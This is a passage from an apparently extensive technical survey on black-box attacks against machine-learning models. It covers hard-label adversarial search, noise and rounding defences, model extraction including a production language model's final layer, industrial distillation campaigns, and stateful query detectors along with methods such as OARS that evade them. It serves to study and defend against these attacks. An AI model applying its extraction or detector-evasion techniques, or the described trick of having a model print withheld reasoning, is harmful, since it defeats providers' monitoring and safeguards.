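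If all entries are equally large and the search makes no errors, the bound guarantees every sign. Real gradients are uneven. If the average entry is a tenth of the largest, the guarantee falls to n/10, which means only 55% of the signs. Blind guessing is far worse in large spaces, though. A companion result puts the number of random sign patterns needed for a cosine of just 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 picture, with even odds of success, at about 15 trillion. (The paper prints this as 1.5¹³, evidently a misprint for 1.5 × 10¹³.)

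A modest guarantee is still useful because an attack can succeed even when many of the signs are wrong. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took the true gradient signs for 1,000 ImageNet pictures, kept a random 20% of them and set the rest by coin toss. About half of the coin tosses come out right, so roughly 60% of all the signs were correct. One step of size 0.05 in the resulting direction fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the pictures. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) kept the signs of the largest 30% of gradient entries and fooled models on three datasets about 70% of the time.

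A linear classifier shows why. If its weights are equal in size, the correct 20% shift the score by a fifth of the maximum, while the random remainder mostly cancels out. For 150,528 input values, this shift is still about 78 times that from a typical random pattern.

The best white-box attacks take many steps, so the comparison with the one-step attack doesn't show that hard-label attacks match them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found their hard-label attack about as effective as stronger white-box attacks, but they tested it on only 100 handwritten digits and 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. Hard-label attacks can do better than gradient attacks against defences that make the gradient unreliable. Chen and Gu report that some defended models' measured accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under a standard gradient attack.

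*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that an attacker needs many queries when they can't predict the model's decision boundary from knowing the task and the training method, so that any one alteration is unlikely to fool the model they face. Ordinary image classifiers seem more predictable than that. DPAttack finds a good starting point from the picture alone, and models trained for the same task tend to have overlapping boundaries.

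### Hiding and rounding the scores

A developer can choose how much detail the model returns. With confidence scores, an attacker can measure the slope of the loss along any direction v from two queries:

( J(x + h·v) − J(x) ) / h

where h is a small step. Measuring the whole gradient this way takes one query per input value plus one for the starting point, about a tenth of what ten-step binary searches require. Ilyas and colleagues cut the number much further by assuming that neighbouring pixels, and successive steps of the attack, have similar gradients. Their successful attacks on an ImageNet classifier averaged 1,117 queries, and 4.6% of attempts failed within a budget of 10,000.

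Hiding the scores therefore looked like a strong defence in 2018, when the main alternative to using them was the Boundary Attack, which needed 1.2 million queries. It looks much weaker now that DPAttack has succeeded with an average of 180 queries, using labels alone. These results show that an attacker can succeed without scores, but they don't measure how many extra queries hiding scores now requires, because the three tests had different targets and goals and attacks that use scores have also improved.

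Rounding the scores hinders the attacker no more than hiding them, since anyone who receives rounded scores can ignore them and use the label. Often the attacker only has to take larger steps. Suppose the toy classifier rounds its score to one decimal place. Raising the first input by 0.01 changes the true score from 0.20 to 0.23, and the attacker sees 0.2 both times. Raising it by 0.1 changes the displayed score from 0.2 to 0.5, which gives the correct weight of 3. On a neural network, larger steps make the estimated slope less accurate, so rounding hinders the attacker somewhat. But every point where the rounded score jumps is another boundary that the attacker can locate by binary search.

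### Adding noise to the answers

Random errors do more damage to a simple attack. If 5% of answers are wrong, about 40% of ten-step binary searches will contain at least one error, and a single error sends the search into the wrong half of the range. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed 5% of a digit classifier's answers, HopSkipJump's typical change to an input became nearly four times as large.

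The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. If 5% of answers are changed independently at random, about 7% of ten-step searches contain an error with three votes per step, and about 1% with five. Repeating every query equally often wastes queries because some points are noisier or matter more. PopSkipJump estimates the noise during the search and uses extra queries only where they help. With 5% of answers changed, it produced alterations as small as those produced without noise, using about a third more queries than HopSkipJump.

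If noise makes the model give the wrong answer with probability q, the term 0.64·B in the formula for the accuracy of a gradient estimate becomes 0.64·(1 − 2q)²·B. To keep the same accuracy, the attacker has to multiply the number of probes by 1/(1 − 2q)².

| Answers the model randomly gets wrong | Probes needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
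| 40% | 25 times |

Honest users experience the errors in the left-hand column, and the noise would make most applications useless long before it multiplied the attacker's work by 25.

Practical defences try to avoid this trade-off by adding randomness that mainly affects inputs near the boundary, where attackers spend most of their queries. They may randomly crop the picture, add noise to it, or switch off parts of the network. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested all three methods and concluded that they added almost no robustness. The defence in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) adds noise to the model's internal layers, so that measurements of g(v) vary from one attempt to the next.

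That conclusion applies to the size of the alteration but not to the number of queries. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump could need a million queries for one picture. At 1,000 queries a day this would take 2.7 years, so noise can be a useful defence for an online service with strict limits. Someone with a device that runs 100 inferences a second would need less than three hours.

A developer can stop an attacker from averaging by making the disturbance a fixed function of the input, so that the same picture always gets the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026) does this to defend against model copying. The benefit against a search for adversarial examples is doubtful. If the disturbance changes unpredictably between nearly identical pictures, the attacker can still average the answers by altering one pixel slightly before each query. If it changes smoothly, the disturbed model is another classifier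 with its own boundary, and an adversarial example found on it will fool every device that runs the same model with the same disturbance.

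## Rebuilding the model from its answers

Hard-label attacks use the model's answers to alter one picture at a time, but an attacker can also use the answers to build a copy of the model. The copy runs on the attacker's own computer, where nobody counts queries and the gradient is easy to compute. This turns inference access into model access, leaving the attacker in much the same position as someone who has extracted a model from an app's files or memory, even if the original model never leaves a data centre.

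### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how cheap this could be. They studied online services that trained models for customers and answered queries with precise confidence scores. All of these services supported logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

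Here x is the input, w the weights and b a constant called the bias. Anyone who knows p can reverse the formula:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b

Each answer therefore gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown weights. Suppose the hidden model has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Input | Probability returned | ln( p / (1 − p) ) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
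| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | b = 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | w₁ + b = 2.50 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | w₂ + b = −0.50 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. A model of this form with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, so recovering it takes n + 1 queries, however much data its owner used to train it.

Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place would hardly protect this model. The attacker would see 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 and calculate weights of 1.79 and −0.81, which still have the right signs.

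Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models with an average of 41 queries each, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's services. These attacks took between 650 and 4,013 queries and at most 35 minutes, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

The BigML models were decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests, so there was no equation to solve. But the confidence score often differed between the tree's end points. The attackers could use the score to tell which path an input had taken, then change the input's values one at a time to find the test at each branch.

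A neural network gives equations too, but they aren't linear, and the attacker solves them approximately by training a copy to reproduce the scores. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the top labels, they still reached more than 99% agreement for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

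### Exact copies and working copies

Two networks can have different weights but compute the same function, as a model disguised by DynaMO and its original do, and no query would reveal the difference. An attacker who sees only labels can recover even less. For example, a logistic regression with weights 4 and −2 and a bias of 1 always gives the same label as the one above, though its probabilities are more extreme. "Exact" recovery means recovery up to differences that don't affect the outputs the attacker sees.

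A working copy only has to give the same answers most of the time. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, define this as

P( copy's label for x = original's label for x ) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the permitted rate of disagreement and x comes from some chosen distribution. The choice of distribution matters. When Tramèr and colleagues gave themselves only 1,112 queries for their neural network, the copy agreed with it on 98.2% of test inputs but on 94.3% of inputs spread evenly over the whole input space. An adversarial example isn't an ordinary input, so a high score on test data may flatter the copy.

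Any input that fools an exact copy of a model also fools the original. An inexact copy can be enough for an attack if its gradient points in roughly the right direction near the input that the attacker wants to alter. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that matching the signs of 60% of the gradient's components may be enough. Matching the original's labels doesn't guarantee this, because two models can give the same answer at a point and have different gradients there.

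Tramèr and colleagues tested a rough copy in another white-box attack, which uses gradients to reconstruct the faces of people in a model's training data. The face-recognition model had 412,160 unknowns, and they made the copy with only a tenth as many queries. The faces reconstructed from the copy still looked the same as those from the original. Reconstructing all 40 people's faces by querying the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries, nearly 20 times as many as making the copy. The same saving should apply to adversarial examples. Copying is wasteful for a single picture unless it needs very many trials, but an attacker who wants hundreds of pictures has to make the copy only once.

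### Where the linear pieces meet

Exact recovery is possible for some neural networks because of the way they are built. The most common type of hidden neuron, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, computes

max(0, z), where z = w·x + b

A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input z is negative and z itself otherwise. A network of such neurons is linear as long as no neuron switches between these two states. Where one does switch, the network's output has a kink, which an attacker can use to recover the neuron's weights.

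Suppose one neuron contributes 4·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ − 1) to the output. An attacker who can see the output sets x₂ to 0 and raises x₁ from 0. At x₁ = 1, the slope changes by 4. The attacker then measures the slope for x₂ on both sides of the same point and finds a change of −8. The ratio of the changes, 1 : −2, gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor, which the next layer can absorb. The bias b follows from the position of this point, because x₁ − 2x₂ + b is zero there, so b = −1.

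This leaves one ambiguity:

max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z)

A neuron with all its signs reversed would produce the same kink. The two versions differ only by the term z, which has no kink and could come from elsewhere in the network. The attacker therefore has to work out separately which side of the kink the neuron is active on, a step called sign recovery. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can calculate its outputs and use them to recover the second layer in the same way, and so on through the network, although small errors accumulate with each layer.

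An attacker who sees only labels cannot measure the slopes of the model's output, but can use the decision boundary, which is made of flat pieces that meet at bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker finds the boundary by binary search, follows it to a bend and measures the boundary's direction on each side. The difference between the two directions reveals the neuron's weights combined with the effect of the earlier layers. With many bends from the same neuron, the attacker can separate the weights from that effect.

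### How large a network can an attacker recover?

In 2020, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated model extraction as an attack on a cipher. Using the model's raw scores, they copied a digit classifier with about 100,000 weights in roughly 3 million queries. But the step that recovered the sign of each neuron's weights took time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed the exponential step and tested their method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million weights. However, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, point out that this test assumed the attacker already had every neuron's weights up to sign, from a method that couldn't work in the deeper layers. They set out to fix that method, and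 Ito and colleagues credit them with demonstrating complete extraction of trained networks from raw scores.

Work on attacks that use only the model's labels has followed a similar course. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the first such attack in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. It took several hours on one processor core for a network of 100,000 weights, but its sign recovery again took exponential time. A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented a polynomial-time method. According to Ito and colleagues, its tests on trained networks used neuron states taken from inside the model, which a real attacker couldn't access.

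Hard-label model extraction is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo showed that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack. The attacker needs an input that switches the neuron off, and finding one becomes exponentially harder with depth. They proposed inferring the neuron's weights from kinks in the next layer instead.

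Their 2026 attack is, to their knowledge, the first to extract trained deep networks from labels alone, without any information from inside the network. It recovers most signs by reanalysing bends that the attacker has already collected. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, where the researchers supplied everything else without error, it got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the older method. *Normal Alignment* (2026), from the same month, describes another improvement to sign recovery.

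For the complete attack, Ito and colleagues used much smaller networks, with 16 neurons in each hidden layer:

| Trained on | Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Queries | Same label as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Pictures of clothing | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Pictures of clothing | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

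The attack recovered every neuron except those that were never or almost never active, and the recovered weights were nearly exact. The last column comes from 100,000 inputs of random noise, so it doesn't directly measure agreement on digits or clothing.

At 100 inferences a second, 5.3 billion queries would take about 20 months and 106 billion about 33 years. Networks this small run far faster than that on an ordinary computer. But even 5.3 billion queries would take more than 14,000 years through an online service that allows 1,000 a day.

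These networks differ greatly from the models people use. ResNet-50 has nearly 2,000 times as many weights, and the attack requires a fully connected network, which ResNet-50 isn't. The attacker must also know the architecture, and the model must compute with high precision and accept arbitrarily precise inputs. An ordinary picture file allows only 256 values per colour, which is too coarse for following a boundary closely, and many models that run on phones also round their weights.

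Rebuilding a model could take far fewer queries than it does now. A label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits, so about 70,000 labels could in principle determine 13,546 numbers to five decimal places. The attack used more than 75,000 times as many. But an attacker who only wants an adversarial example has little reason to wait for better methods, because DPAttack already fools a full-sized ResNet-50 with 180 queries on average.

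### The last layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exactly recovered the final layer of two commercial language models, OpenAI's ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000.

A language model picks its next token from a list of tens of thousands. The layers before the last one summarise the text so far in a much shorter list of numbers, h, and the last layer turns it into a score for every token:

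z = W·h

W has one row per token. In a toy model with three tokens and two numbers in h, if the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third score is always the sum of the first two. An attacker who collects several sets of scores can notice this and conclude that h contains two numbers. The same analysis gave 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, sizes that OpenAI had not published. It also reveals W, except for an unknown mixing of its columns that the earlier layers could undo.

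The attack needed scores for all the tokens, but OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the few most likely ones. The interface also let users raise the score of any token they chose, so the attackers could raise a few at a time until those tokens appeared among the most likely, then subtract the amount they had added.

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to make the attack harder. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues suggest, as one defence, refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities. An attacker can still carry out the attack without the probabilities, but it costs about ten times as much.

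The last layer alone isn't much use for fooling the model, because an attacker also needs the gradient through every earlier layer to compute how a change in the prompt affects the answer.

### Copying abilities by the million

In the largest known attempts to copy models by querying them, the copiers trained another model on the target's outputs rather than trying to recover its weights. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

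In a joint advisory from September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity), accuse six Chinese companies of rebuilding American models from their answers without permission. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

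China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a common and neutral technique.

The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, months after the first version of R1. The data may have gone into later versions, but the advisory's dates can't all be right.

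Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the same companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

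All these efforts were aimed at gaining capabilities, not at crafting adversarial inputs. Anthropic lists coding, tool use and reasoning among the targets, and the US agencies give a similar list. A model trained on Claude's answers may become better at programming, but its architecture and other training data can be quite different from Claude's, so its gradients needn't be similar.

The campaigns still matter for restricting access because they show how a determined customer gets around limits on individual accounts. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account. The US agencies describe resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from, and buyers who automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one.

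The campaign that OpenAI reported on 30 September involved even fewer prompts per user. On 24 and 25 July 2026, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). By 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

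Their target was the model's reasoning, which it writes before its final answer and which OpenAI withholds from users. OpenAI explains in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and had the model write it out in plain text. Nobody broke the encryption or got into a database. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a core cluster of the activity, though it wasn't sure that all of it was connected. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence for the attribution.

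OpenAI banned accounts and fixed the flaw, then added more protections in November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The interface now discards the protected reasoning if a user edits an earlier message. It also checks whether the instructions the model sends to other software contain reasoning.

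O'Shei, a software blogger, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them. When a model works on a long task alone, its reasoning often contains the first sign that something has gone wrong, and a customer who can't read it may notice the problem only after it has caused damage.

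## Limiting and monitoring queries

OpenAI responded to the distillation campaign partly by banning accounts. An online model's provider can also make users identify themselves, limit how many queries each account can send, charge for each query, and look for series of queries that resemble an attack.

### Price and account limits

Price alone deters few attackers. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that online image-recognition services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At that price, the original Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would cost at least $1,200 per picture, while DPAttack's average of 180 queries would cost less than 30 cents.

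A cap on each account slows an attack only until the attacker opens more accounts. If an attack needs N queries and each account may send L a day, an attacker with k accounts needs

N / (k · L) days

The table assumes a cap of 1,000 queries a day, spread evenly over the day.

| Queries needed | 1 account | 10 accounts | 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 4.3 hours | 26 minutes | 3 minutes |
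| 10,000 | 10 days | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 years | 100 days | 10 days |

The cap is therefore only as effective as the identity check behind it. If anyone with an email address can open an account, an attacker can open a hundred at almost no cost. Requiring a payment card or company registration makes this harder, but honest users then lose time and anonymity. Even so, the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

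Content filters can impose a stricter limit, because they can punish users for what they submit. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter marks as forbidden, and c₀ and c_flagged are the respective costs per query. Facebook let users put 1,000 photos in an album but stopped them posting for a day after seven violations. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from such rules that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

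Most hard-label attacks do badly by this measure because half or more of their queries land on the side the filter flags when they search for the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues changed the search to start from a picture the filter accepts and move back towards the original in small steps, stopping at the first flag. Each measurement of the boundary then triggers one flag, however many steps it takes.

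In a test on a commercial nudity detector with 200 pictures, a modified version of the RayS attack needed 79 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255 per colour value, which is visible. The original attack needed 172. If each account is allowed seven violations, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. Limiting flagged queries works only for filters, because other models, such as those that read road signs, have no forbidden answers to count.

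### How a detector compares queries

Stateful detection means keeping a record of past queries to spot a series that looks like an attack. It relies on the fact that the attacks described earlier submit many slightly different versions of one picture. Its first designers assumed that honest users seldom do this.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea with a detector that keeps a separate record for each account and uses a neural network to measure how similar pictures are. If a new picture is too close, on average, to the 50 most similar ones in the record, the service bans the account. An attacker can then continue from another account. Feng and colleagues found that six standard attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier needed 2 to 21 accounts per picture and succeeded at least 98% of the time.

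Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, closed that gap with one record for all accounts. Their detector handles each picture as follows:

1. It sorts every colour value, from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide, so that most small changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values, called a window. (For ImageNet pictures, the windows are 50 long.) A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and so 3,053 windows.
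3. It turns each window into a number with a one-way hash function, after mixing in a secret random value so that attackers can't predict the result.
4. It keeps the 50 largest numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. It compares the fingerprint with all the stored ones. If more than 25 of the 50 numbers match those of any earlier picture, it rejects the query.

A row of eight values and windows of three show why small changes don't hide a picture. Here the attacker raises every value by 8:

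| | Values | Bins | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12, 48, 130, 131, 90, 210, 33, 160 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 1, 4, 0, 3 | 002, 022, 221, 214, 140, 403 |
| Altered | 20, 56, 138, 139, 98, 218, 41, 168 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 4, 0, 3 | 012, 122, 221, 214, 140, 403 |

Only the second value moves into another bin, and four of the six windows still match.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image classifiers, mostly with a size limit of 0.05. Blacklight detected four of the attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries and the slower Boundary Attack after 19 to 48. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test pictures. Li and colleagues chose to reject queries rather than ban accounts, partly because an honest user then loses only one answer to a false alarm instead of the whole account.

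The service empties the record once a day to save space. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the record to be emptied would have needed about three years to complete the fastest of the five attacks.

### Learning what the detector misses

Attackers can also learn from rejections, and Feng and colleagues designed an attack strategy, OARS, that uses them. The attacker first submits altered pictures at various distances from one another and notes which ones the service rejects, to estimate how far apart two queries must be to pass as unrelated. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack with steps of at least that size, and draws a new random change whenever the service rejects a query.

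Larger steps work against Blacklight because they change more of the windows it fingerprints. If colour values are spread evenly across the bins, changing each value by 1 moves about 2% of them into another bin, and about two-thirds of 20-value windows stay the same. Changing each value by 8 moves 16%, and only about 3% of windows stay the same. However, larger steps also make the attacker's estimate of the gradient less accurate.

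Feng and colleagues tested OARS with six attacks against four detectors, including Blacklight, generally on 100 inputs and with up to 100,000 queries each. These are three of their results for an ImageNet classifier protected by Blacklight, with a size limit of 0.05:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success without OARS | Success with OARS | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | A chosen wrong label | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
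| SurFree | Top label | Any wrong label | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | A chosen wrong label | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |

Even the last of these would cost only about $28 to $41 at the prices above.

A stricter threshold helped little. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight also flag pictures that were less alike, every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The change raised the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small pictures. At those rates, a service with 10 million queries a day would wrongly reject 90,000 of them instead of 20,000.

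Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain why no choice of threshold avoids this problem. Let H(x) be the fingerprint of picture x, δ the attacker's change, and τ the distance below which the detector calls two fingerprints similar. Then

detection rate = P( ‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ )

false-alarm rate = P( ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ τ )

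where x₁ and x₂ are two honest pictures. Raising τ can't lower either probability, so a defender who wants to catch more attacks has to accept more false alarms. The attacker, meanwhile, can lower the detection rate by making δ larger. In measurements on ImageNet, Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA both did worse once the random changes had a standard deviation above 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale.

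An attacker can also exploit how a particular detector measures similarity. Changing a single value in a Blacklight window changes its hash completely. In the row of eight values, moving just the third and sixth into other bins would change all six windows. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, combined this technique with the Boundary Attack and got past Blacklight without first probing it at length.

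Attacks that need fewer queries give a detector less evidence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran DPAttack against the Blacklight detector with its standard ImageNet settings, a budget of 100 queries and a perturbation size limit of 0.05. They counted an attack as a failure if Blacklight flagged it even once. Blacklight detected the ordinary version of DPAttack about 77% of the time, and the attack succeeded on 22% to 24.5% of images. When they added random noise to each perturbation, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and 41% to 43% succeeded. Blacklight detected the other attacks they tested, which had no added noise, at least 95% of the time.

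The 0% detection rate covers both failed and successful attacks, and more than half of the attacks did not succeed within the 100 queries. A longer attack would give Blacklight more chances to find a match. But an attacker who can choose among many pictures may not mind failing on half of them.

### When honest traffic looks like an attack

Blacklight's low false-alarm rates were measured on collections of unrelated photographs, whereas successive frames from a fixed security camera share the same background. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 successive camera stills. It flagged all 100 sequences as attacks with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings.

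Lee and colleagues' own detector, from June 2026, adds a second test. It first groups similar pictures, using randomised bins to make the grouping harder to evade. It then tracks, across the group, the model's score for the class the model gave the first picture. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift. The researchers expected the scores of ordinary camera frames to vary without drifting.

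They check for one with the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for whether the values in a series depend on earlier values:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of scores, and ρₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart. The sum runs over several values of k. The detector raises an alarm if uncorrelated scores would produce a Q that large less than 2.5% of the time.

The next table shows how many sequences of each kind the detectors flagged, out of 100. The first figure in each cell is for CIFAR-10 and the second for ImageNet.

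| Sequence of 50 queries | Blacklight, standard settings | Blacklight, tuned for fewer errors | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Lee and colleagues report average false-alarm rates of 0% for CIFAR-10 and 6% for ImageNet in longer streams that mixed attacks with ordinary pictures and shuffled camera stills. Blacklight's rates were 31% and 42%.

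The new detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it can classify a sequence, and on ImageNet it took about 45 on average to identify an attack. Half of DPAttack's successful attacks on ResNet-50 needed 39 or fewer queries, so many might succeed before the detector identifies them. Lee and colleagues didn't test the detector against DPAttack.

They tested OARS, which failed against their similarity check on all 20 pictures from each dataset within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence for the check than it looks, because their version of OARS also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% of the time with one of the same attacks and 98% with the other.

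Moving cameras might also cause false alarms in the second test. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows in the picture and the model's score for it probably rises from frame to frame, which is the kind of drift the detector is meant to catch. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes measuring how the attacker's changes develop from query to query instead of how similar the pictures are.

### Limits on an offline device

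These methods don't work when a model runs offline on the attacker's own device, because nobody else can see the queries. The attacker also has no account to lose and pays only for electricity. To limit queries in this case, the developer has to build the limit into the device or make the device depend on a server.

The first option is a counter in protected hardware, which would enforce the limit on inferences that Abdollahi and colleagues suggest building into a TEE. The counter has to keep its value through a restart, or the attacker can reset it by switching the device off. But if each location in flash memory lasts for 100,000 writes, a camera that saves the count to the same location 30 times a second will wear it out in under an hour. The TEE could instead deduct 1,000 inferences at a time and save the new total before using them. An attacker who cut the power would then lose any of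 the 1,000 that were still unused.

Limiting queries works well for face unlock on phones, where the phone requires the passcode after a few failed attempts. The limit can be very low because it applies only to failures and the owner has another way in. A camera that reads road signs can't count failures because it has no way to detect which of its answers are wrong. It would have to count every frame, so any limit high enough for a single journey would also allow enough queries for many attacks.

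The second option is periodic online authorisation. The device fetches a signed permit for a set period or number of inferences and stops when the permit runs out. The provider can refuse to renew it for a device with strange usage, such as a car that never moves but processes pictures all night. However, the provider sees only how much the device computes, so an attacker who stays within normal usage looks like any other customer. An attacker can also divide the work among several devices, each with its own allowance, just as they would among accounts, although extra devices cost more than extra accounts.

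Moving inference to a server lets the provider count and compare queries, which it cannot do when the model runs on an offline device. But it also removes most of the reasons for running a model on a device, including the privacy that SafetyCore offers. In vehicles, the delay matters more, because a car moving at 30 metres a second travels three metres while it waits a tenth of a second for an answer. At $1 per 1,000 queries, sending 30 pictures a second from a camera would also cost $108 an hour, though a manufacturer with its own servers would presumably pay much less.

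| Way to restore a limit | Latency | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter in protected hardware | Almost no delay | The model stops when the allowance runs out | No data leaves the device |
| Periodic online authorisation | No delay while the permit lasts | The model stops if the device can't renew its permit | The provider learns when and how much the owner uses the model |
| Inference on a server | A network round trip for every answer | No answers without a connection | The provider receives every input |

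### When the system can't refuse to answer

A photo service can reject a query with little harm, since the user can try again or do without, but an aircraft a few seconds from touchdown still needs the runway's position. Valentin's framework lets the model reject unfamiliar pictures, but a pilot or another instrument then has to take over. Breaking off the landing and climbing away, known as a go-around, takes time and fuel and carries its own risks. In a car, a driver who hasn't been watching the road may need several seconds to take control.

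Occasional refusals are easier to tolerate. If a detector wrongly rejected 0.1% of frames at random, a camera recording 30 frames per second would lose fewer than two a minute, and the system could fill the gaps from neighbouring frames. But similarity detectors are most likely to reject a long run of nearly identical frames, which is what a camera records on a steady approach.

Giving a suspected attacker false answers would be worse still. Feng and colleagues point out that a service that responds to a repeated picture with a random label can misclassify an unaltered picture. In a vehicle, this defence could cause the error it was meant to prevent. With a strict limit, an attacker who can trigger a refusal in another person's car may not need to fool its model.

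Refusing queries on the attacker's own test unit would harm nobody else, but the manufacturer has to ship the same software to every customer, so the refusals would also apply in their vehicles. The manufacturer could let the model run only when other sensors show that the vehicle is moving, although an attacker with the unit on a workbench can feed it false sensor readings. The device could also keep answering and save a record of suspicious queries for the next service visit, but an attacker has no reason to bring it in.

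## Attacks prepared on another model: restricting the dataset and varying the copies

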